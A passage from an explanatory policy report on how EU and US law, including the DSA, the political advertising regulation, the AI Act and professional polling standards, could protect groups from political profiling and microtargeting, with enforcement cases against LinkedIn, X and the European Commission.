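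A Californian could therefore find out that a data company has marked her as a likely supporter of a party, and tell it to stop selling the label. She might not be able to make the company delete it, because the right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer". The Act's list of sensitive personal information includes religious beliefs and union membership but not political opinions. The Act applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it doesn't cover parties or most campaigns. Like the GDPR, it excludes aggregate information about a group if nobody can reasonably link that information to a person or household.

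Stricter laws would have to withstand challenges under the First Amendment. The main precedent is a 2011 Supreme Court case, Sorrell v. IMS Health. Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, which data companies turned into reports that helped drug companies' sales staff tailor their pitches. Vermont prohibited the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The court struck the law down by six votes to three. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and that Vermont had disfavoured one kind of speaker with one kind of message, since others, such as researchers, could still use the same records. The dissenting judges saw the law as an ordinary regulation of commerce.

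Political microtargeting closely resembles the drug marketing in Sorrell v. IMS Health, and courts protect political persuasion more strongly than marketing. A state law forbidding only campaigns to infer voters' opinions would single out political speakers and would probably fail. A privacy law that applied to everyone would have a better chance, since the Sorrell majority suggested that the case would have been different if Vermont had adopted a more coherent policy. In 2021 an Illinois court let a lawsuit proceed against Clearview AI, which made facial recognition profiles from photographs on the internet. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its analysis of public pictures. The judge accepted that speech was involved but found the state's consent requirement for biometric data justified.

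Legal scholars disagree about how far the Vermont ruling reaches. Jane Bambauer argues that data generally deserve constitutional protection, because restricting them restricts what people can learn. Neil Richards replies that most rules on the trade in personal data are constitutional, and that treating every use of data as speech would make much ordinary regulation impossible.

Bambauer's argument is strongest for group estimates. A firm that publishes the 49% figure comments on a public question without exposing anyone's record, so American courts would apply strict scrutiny to a law against publishing it. European legislators have more freedom to regulate such figures, but they too would have to respect freedom of expression and the work of statisticians.

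## Which rules and institutions could protect groups?

Existing rules mostly limit what people may do with political labels, and some evidence suggests that they work. LinkedIn dropped one way of targeting adverts after a complaint under EU law, and Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU. Hardly any rule covers published estimates about groups, such as the 49% for the driving-charge district. Most proposals that would cover them would also restrict pollsters and statistical offices.

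| Option | Step it reaches | Who enforces it | Evidence that it works | Cost to research and polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on adverts targeted by sensitive data | Use | European Commission and national regulators | LinkedIn changed its product | None |
| EU political advertising regulation | Use | National authorities | Large platforms left the market | Very low |
| EU ban on deducing opinions from biometric data | Label | National authorities | Little so far | Very low |
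| Limits on anonymised data and models | Estimate and label | An independent body, if created | None | High |
| Recommenders trained to ignore politics | Label | The platform | One experiment on a reconstruction | Low |
| Collective complaints and lawsuits | Label and use | Regulators and courts | Large penalties, after long delays | Low |
| Impact assessments that count groups | All three | Mostly the organisation itself | Little | Moderate |
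| Data trusts and cooperatives | Estimate and label | Trustees or members | A few small examples | Moderate |
| Indigenous data governance | All three | The community | Long-running surveys in Canada | Moderate |
| India's community data rights | Estimate | Trustees and a new regulator | None | Possibly high |
| Professional standards | Estimate and label | Professional bodies and review boards | Modest | Low to moderate |

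### Banning adverts based on sensitive data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 26(3) forbids platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, such as data revealing political opinions. The ban has applied to the largest platforms, including X, since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

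The ban is stricter than the GDPR, under which explicit consent can make such profiling lawful. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) explains that a platform may not show the advert even with the person's consent, regardless of who did the profiling. The ban also covers inferred data. The board gives the example of a company that infers people's religion from their visits to places of worship or their food shopping, and uses those predictions to show an advert.

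*Privacy win*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, describes how campaigners tested the ban by aiming an innocuous advert at members of particular LinkedIn groups, including one for the Dutch party GroenLinks. They also switched on a function that extends an advert to people with similar attributes, so the audience could include people who had never joined the group. In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn to explain how it complied with the ban. LinkedIn then withdrew group-based targeting, according to a statement by the commissioner Thierry Breton that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. PPC Land's *LinkedIn discontinues group-based ad targeting to comply with DSA* reports that the company denied breaking the law, and that the change applied to campaigns launched after 7 June 2024. The ban led a large platform to change its product within months, without a court ruling or a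 fine.

### X's advertising categories

Paul Bouchaud, who works with the non-profit auditing group AI Forensics, downloaded their own data from X and found that an advertiser had reached them through a category implying far-right views, according to Civitates' *Grantee Spotlight*. Bouchaud had been researching political extremism, so the label reflected an interest in the far right rather than support for it.

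In *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, Bouchaud (2025) examined adverts that ran on X between September 2023 and May 2025. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of their adverts, and X's archive lists some of the keywords that advertisers chose. Advertisers can target or exclude people who have posted a keyword or interacted with a post containing it. Bouchaud exported the adverts of selected advertisers and looked for sensitive keywords, such as the names of politicians, parties and illnesses. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the French energy company TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians.

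X's policy forbids advertisers from targeting people by political affiliation. Yet the company offered them more than 10,000 "conversation topics", including "Politician: Marine Le Pen" and "Political affiliation - Rassemblement National", her party. Advertisers may exclude a keyword to avoid ugly arguments, but a topic that names a political affiliation is very hard to explain as anything other than a way to target people by affiliation.

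The archive did not show all the targeting. French officials ran a public debate about a proposed nuclear reactor at Gravelines and advertised it on X. For two of the adverts, which X showed 8.9 million times, the archive listed only keywords such as "nuclear reactor" and "democracy". Data that volunteers had downloaded from their own accounts showed that these adverts were also aimed at people resembling the followers of certain accounts, including the politicians Michel Barnier and Bruno Le Maire and the liberal group in the European Parliament. A person could be in that audience without ever having followed a politician, because of what similar users did.

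Bouchaud could do this research only because X discloses more than its competitors. The archives for Facebook and Instagram break down an advert's audience only by age, gender and location, so nobody outside Meta could repeat the test there. A regulator who relies on disclosure will tend to catch the company that discloses most. The remedy is to require the same detail from every company. X did not grant the automated access needed for a full survey, so the study covered an arbitrary selection of advertisers. It shows that the practice existed but not how common it was, and it did not determine whether anyone broke the law.

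Nine organisations filed a complaint against X under Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act on 14 July 2025, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025). They argue in CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) that targeting ads with sensitive data lets interest groups influence public opinion at scale, whatever any one advertiser intends.

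The Commission fined X €120 million that December, but for other breaches: an opaque advert archive, poor access to data for researchers and a misleading "verified" mark (IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and data access, and gave it six months to carry the plan out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)). X is fighting the fine, and El Plural's *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026) reports that the Commission will defend it in court despite US support for the company. The fine helps indirectly, because better archives would make sensitive targeting easier to detect, but it did not decide whether X's categories were lawful.

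### The Commission's own campaign

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA, had itself used X's tools in September 2023 to advertise its message-scanning proposal. Bouchaud counted nine versions of the advert in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovenia. X had shown them about 2.2 million times in total.

All of them excluded people linked to a long list of keywords, including "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Viktor Orban", "Alternative für Deutschland", "Christian" and "Nazi". A user who had posted the word "Brexit" was excluded whether or not they supported it. noyb, which complained to the EU's data protection supervisor, thought the Commission clearly wanted to reach only liberal and left-wing users. The list mostly supports that, although it also contained "communism" and the left-wing Irish party Sinn Féin. Somebody may instead have wanted to avoid users with strong political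 views of any kind. In either case, the Commission was choosing people by their presumed politics.

noyb's *C073-01 European Commission* dates the supervisor's reprimand to 13 December 2024. The supervisor held the Commission responsible even though X had done the sorting. It saw no need for a fine because the Commission had stopped. The Commission told Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data watchdog finds* (2024) that it would assess the decision. The ruling came under the version of the GDPR that binds EU institutions. Article 26(3) could not have produced it, since that article binds the platform and not the advertiser. noyb also complained about X to the Dutch authority in 2023.

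### Reaching the same people without profiling them

Zard, Goga and colleagues distinguish three readings of Article 26(3) in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*. The narrowest only forbids advertisers to pick an explicit category, such as "Christian". A broader one also forbids criteria that indirectly reveal something sensitive, such as frequent visits to a church. The broadest forbids using any data that could reveal it, which might include all location data. Targeting by X's "Political affiliation" topics would be illegal under all three readings. The Commission's use of the keyword "brexit" would be illegal under the last two, and targeting people who resemble Barnier's followers might be illegal only under the broadest.

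Zard and colleagues' more damaging point is that advertisers can avoid the ban without using personal data. A party that wants to reach Muslims can advertise on YouTube channels made for Muslims. The party learns nothing about individual viewers, so it isn't profiling them, but its message reaches much the same people. Zard and colleagues call this "contextual micro-targeting" and want the law to cover any method that estimates a person's association with a sensitive trait.

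Extending limits on political targeting to contextual adverts would be a mistake if it stopped parties from advertising in a religious newspaper, which they have done for generations. Contextual adverts also do less harm in one way, because they leave no record that a government or employer could later obtain. They can still carry a divisive message to a minority or discourage its members from voting. A rule against voter suppression would deal with the latter better than a rule about data, because it would apply however the advertiser found the audience.

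With automated delivery, an advertiser may ask the platform to find people likely to respond, and the software may choose churchgoers or conservatives even though nobody specified those groups. Zard and colleagues would prohibit such systems unless the platform can disclose the criteria the systems use. Platforms currently disclose much less. In one experiment on YouTube, profiles that had opted out of personalised adverts got explanations that mentioned only age and general location, although the profiles' searches affected which adverts they saw.

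### The EU's political advertising rules

Regulation 2024/900 deals specifically with political adverts, and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, anyone who uses personal data to target such an advert online must meet three conditions:

1. They collected the data from the person concerned.
2. That person gave explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising.
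3. The targeting does not involve profiling with special category data.

Cambridge Analytica could not have met the first condition for most of the 30 million voters it scored, because it got their data from friends who used an app and from files it bought. The driving-charge firm could not pass its labels to a campaign for online adverts, because a label inferred from purchases is special category data. The targeting rules cover online adverts, so a party may still send newsletters to its subscribers, and ordinary data protection law governs its doorstep records. The news site Pulse-Z therefore goes a little too far in concluding that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible.

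Publishers must also label each advert, disclose who paid for it and how it was targeted, and keep these notices for seven years. MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* adds that all online political adverts will go into a European archive, and that sponsors from outside the EU may not buy these adverts in the three months before an election.

The definition of a political advert is broad. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that it includes messages designed to influence legislation and regulation, and that it can affect civil society groups. A residents' association that paid for an online advert against the driving charge would probably have to comply with the rules.

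Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both said the EU's regulation on political advertising was legally uncertain and hard to put into practice. They stopped before it applied in full, so there has been little chance to see whether its consent rules work on the biggest platforms.

Their withdrawal ended both microtargeted and untargeted paid political adverts on those platforms. Experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to a message's effect, so a campaign loses little if it must show everyone the same advert, but more if it can't buy adverts at all. New parties and small charities probably suffer most, since well-known politicians can already reach a large audience with ordinary posts. The recommender system still determines who sees those posts, using whatever it has learned about each user's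 politics.

Defenders of the law can reply that it did not require the platforms to stop selling political adverts, and that campaigns can still buy space on smaller sites, on posters and in newspapers. A simpler rule might have kept more of the law's benefit. If the EU had allowed platforms to target political adverts only by country, region and language, without asking for consent, the platforms would have had less reason to stop selling them.

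### The ban on reading politics from faces

The EU's AI Act forbids companies to sell or use systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce their political opinions, race, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data include measurements of a person's face, voice or way of walking. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some categorising in law enforcement.

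This is the only one of the three EU rules that forbids making the label, however it is used afterwards. The threat is real but modest. Michal Kosinski reported in 2021 that, given a liberal's face and a conservative's, software could identify which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for humans. Judging a single face in the street is harder, because the person may be neither.

The ban does not affect most of the methods that campaigns and researchers use. The driving-charge firm works with purchases and posts, so this rule would not stop it from labelling residents. The text also refers to categorising people individually, so it might not cover a system that estimated only the political make-up of a crowd. There is still a good reason to treat faces more strictly than purchases, because it is harder for residents to hide their faces in public than to pay in cash.

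### Limiting anonymised data and models

Mühlhoff proposes extending data protection to anonymised data. An organisation would need a legal basis to process it, as it now does for personal data. Consent would not count as a basis if the results could affect others. Anonymising someone's data would no longer count as deleting it.

The proposal also covers trained models. At present, the driving-charge firm could train a model on volunteers' purchases, delete every name and sell the model to a landlord. Under Mühlhoff's rules, the firm would have to state in advance what the model was for and who would use it, and an independent body would have to approve the purpose and the users. Reselling the model or using it for something else would be illegal. Groups that suffer discrimination could demand information about a model and have the model corrected or deleted.

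These rules would cover group estimates, which no EU data law does. But they would also cover a pollster's MRP model, because it is a predictive model, and the census tables a statistical office publishes, because others can use that anonymised data to predict people's race or income. If both needed permission, a government could delay a poll that showed how unpopular it was. Mühlhoff does not want to ban all such processing, and leaves it to political debate to separate beneficial uses from harmful ones.

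A narrower version could leave published totals alone and regulate models when somebody sells them or applies them to individuals. The sale to the landlord would remain illegal, and the pollster could publish the 49% without asking anyone. The FTC took a small step in this direction when it made Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive and its data supplier destroy algorithms built from the Facebook data. But that order followed a proven deception, and Mühlhoff wants protection before anything has gone wrong. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because a company can copy a model in minutes and an anonymised dataset does not show who holds it.

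### Training systems not to learn politics

Platforms could also train their systems not to learn who is on the left or right, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti proposed after their removal experiment on a reconstruction of X's recommender. They argue that regulators otherwise have two bad options. If data protection law does not cover what a recommender learns by accident, a company can use the hidden political information and claim that it never profiled anyone. If it does, a vast number of AI systems break the law. Training systems this way would avoid the choice if it works, but nobody has tried it on a platform's real system.

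Some systems can't be blind to political viewpoint, including Community Notes, which depends on an estimate of each rater's viewpoint. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think X must either obtain the raters' informed consent or give the system up. Asking for consent seems workable, since raters sign up to take part, and it would be better than losing a fact-checking system.

A platform that knows nothing about its users' politics also cannot tell whether it is suppressing posts from one side. Auditors could test for this with the accounts of politicians, or of volunteers who state their views. It would be harder to keep chatbots from inferring a user's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe tests in which models such as GPT-5 inferred a user's gender from the sport they played and changed their career advice, recommending nursing more often to a ballet dancer than to a wrestler. Clues to a person's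 politics are just as scattered through a conversation.

### Complaining and suing together

Collective complaints spare each person from having to notice a small harm and pay a lawyer. Under the GDPR, people can ask a non-profit organisation to act for them, and countries can let such organisations act without being asked. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue Facebook's owner without a mandate from any particular user.

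Complaints filed on behalf of many people can lead to large fines, but the process can take years. In 2018, the French group La Quadrature du Net filed a complaint in France against LinkedIn on behalf of thousands of people. More than six years later, following that complaint, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined LinkedIn €310 million over its analysis of members' behaviour and its targeted adverts.

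Lawsuits for compensation are less reliable. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim against Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users it had allegedly tracked, because the law required proof of damage to each of them. People harmed by an inferred opinion often couldn't provide that proof, since they rarely learn which label lost them a job.

These procedures also assume that members have claims to combine, but most members of the minority described by the 62% figure have none under data protection law. The AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority, so a union could object to a face-analysis system without showing that the system had labelled one of the union's members. Extending that right to other laws would help organised groups without giving them a veto over research.

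### Assessing the effect on groups beforehand

The Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argued in 2016 that data protection has a collective dimension, because analysts now study groups and communities while the law gives rights to individuals. He wanted project assessments to consider effects on groups and society, and thought data protection authorities could represent collective interests that no individual is in a position to defend.

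The GDPR already requires organisations to assess high-risk data processing before they begin it. The assessment covers risks to anyone's rights and freedoms, so it can include people whose data the organisation does not hold, but in practice companies tend to concentrate on security and on the people in their files. They do not have to publish the result. The AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones, to assess high-risk systems before using them and to identify the groups likely to be affected. This requirement would apply to a council but generally not to a private campaign consultancy.

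If the firm with the 62% figure did such an assessment, it would have to ask who is likely to read the figure, whether employers could recognise members of the minority, and whether a figure for the whole country would serve the client as well as one for each town. It might publish only the national figure, or put the views of other groups beside it. It could do all of this without deciding whether the minority has a right to privacy.

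The obvious weakness of a risk assessment is that the firm assesses itself, and its client is paying for the estimate. Austrian Post carried out a risk assessment before selling its political scores, and the data protection authority found fault with it. Publishing the assessment would help, as would review by someone the firm can't dismiss. Algorithmic groups are hard to assess in advance because nobody knows which groups a model will form. A second assessment, after training but before anyone uses the model, could at least examine the groups it has produced.

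### Trusts and cooperatives

In a data trust, people hand control of their data to trustees, who must act in those people's interests. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who vote on how it uses their data. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, lets members contribute health data to research projects they choose. The EU recognised data cooperatives in its Data Governance Act of 2022.

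Collective agreements can help when two neighbours each sell their data cheaply because they expect the other to sell. The neighbours could make a binding agreement to refuse, or bargain together for a better price and a promise not to resell the data.

To protect a whole district, however, the trust would have to include nearly everyone. If 9,000 of the 10,000 adults joined a trust and refused to deal with the firm, the firm could still recruit its 300 volunteers from the remaining 1,000. The estimate would be less reliable if they were unusual, but it would still cover the trust's members. A trust is more useful for data that only its members have, such as the records of people with a rare disease, than for political opinions, which a firm can easily estimate from people outside the trust.

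Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust that did not depend on membership. It wanted to build a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront, and suggested in 2018 that any use of data collected in public places should need approval from an independent body. Critics asked why a company should design the body that would supervise it. Sidewalk Labs dropped the proposed trust in 2019 and the whole project in May 2020. A city council could create a similar body with more legitimacy, since residents can vote the council out.

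### Indigenous data governance and India's proposal

Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in governing data as groups. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under them, an Indigenous people should benefit from data about it and have a say in how the data are collected and used, even if the data do not identify any individual. The principles are a response to the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse, regardless of whom the data describe.

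CARE is voluntary, but there is evidence that communities can manage data about themselves well. First Nations in Canada set out similar principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998. They have run their own health surveys on that basis for more than two decades and collected information that government surveys lacked. Collective control does not have to mean less research, and people may answer more readily when they trust whoever is asking.

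It depends, however, on a legitimate authority, which the Havasupai had and the San did not. Even a legitimate council could block an estimate of how many members oppose it. The principles make most sense for data that a community has supplied, and for groups whose information outsiders have often misused. They offer much less to the young graduates of the driving-charge district.

India considered giving similar rights to almost any community. In July 2020 a government committee chaired by Kris Gopalakrishnan proposed a law on non-personal data, meaning data that do not relate to an identifiable person. The proposal defined a community as a group with common interests and purposes, including groups that exist only online. A trustee would exercise the community's rights over its data and could demand that companies share those data.

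The committee's main aim was to spread the economic value of data, which large foreign companies were keeping to themselves. Its report also discussed harm to communities, but a right to make companies share data does little to protect a community from profiling. The trustee could be a government body, so a ministry might have ended up representing a minority. The committee revised its report in December 2020, and a parliamentary committee later recommended a single law for personal and non-personal data. The government withdrew the data protection bill in 2022. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which replaced it in 2023, does not cover non-personal data.

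Supporters can argue that the failure had more to do with politics and industry resistance than with the idea itself, but the committee never worked out who should represent people who have only one characteristic in common.

### Standards for pollsters and researchers

Professional standards can cover the group estimate without giving anyone a veto over it. The American pollsters' association, AAPOR, already tells its members to disclose their use of AI and not to call simulated answers a poll. A useful disclosure for the 49% estimate would state where the posts came from, how many accounts represent each type of resident (50 accounts for 4,000 older non-graduates, for example), which model labelled the posts, and how often its labels matched people's own answers.

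AAPOR cannot do much to people who ignore it. In 2009 it publicly criticised Gilbert Burnham, who had led a survey of deaths in Iraq, for refusing to disclose parts of his method, but it could not compel him to disclose them. Commercial firms may also regard their methods as trade secrets. In France, a public commission has supervised election polls since 1977 and can make news organisations publish corrections. A state regulator of polls carries its own risk, so its powers should probably be limited to requiring disclosure and correcting false descriptions of a method.

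Minimum group sizes serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. A minimum number of respondents protects readers from unreliable figures. But if the firm reported only types with at least 100 accounts, it would leave out the older non-graduates, who are 40% of the district. A minimum population protects the people described, for instance by ruling out a figure for a street with ten voters.

Hiding one figure is not enough if a reader can calculate it from the others. Suppose the firm withholds only the figure for older non-graduates. The published total is 4,900 supporters, and the other three types account for 3,500 of them. That leaves 1,400 supporters among 4,000 older non-graduates, which is the 35% that the firm withheld. Statistical offices prevent this by hiding a second figure as well. They also need to watch for groups that are nearly unanimous, because publishing a figure of 98%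 for a village of 500 labels almost everybody in it. A minimum group size would not hide the 62%, since the minority has 200,000 members.

Ethics review could consider that figure, but under US federal regulations, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among its risks. A university can therefore approve a study that is safe for each participant without considering how its results will affect the group. Research on public posts often does not get full review, and most private companies have no review board.

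Stanford University has tried requiring researchers to pass a separate review for harm to society before they receive certain grants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 on the first 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The figures are encouraging, but they come from researchers judging a scheme that controlled their funding, and they do not prove that any group was better off.

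Critics usually object that such boards would suppress unwelcome findings. A board with a veto might well refuse a survey showing that a minority holds an unpopular view, depriving the public of evidence it needs. Stanford's reviewers instead asked researchers to identify the risks and plan how to reduce them. For the 62% finding, that might mean consulting members of the minority about the wording of the questions, publishing how many hold the opposite view, and refusing to sell the model behind the figure to anyone who wants to score individuals.
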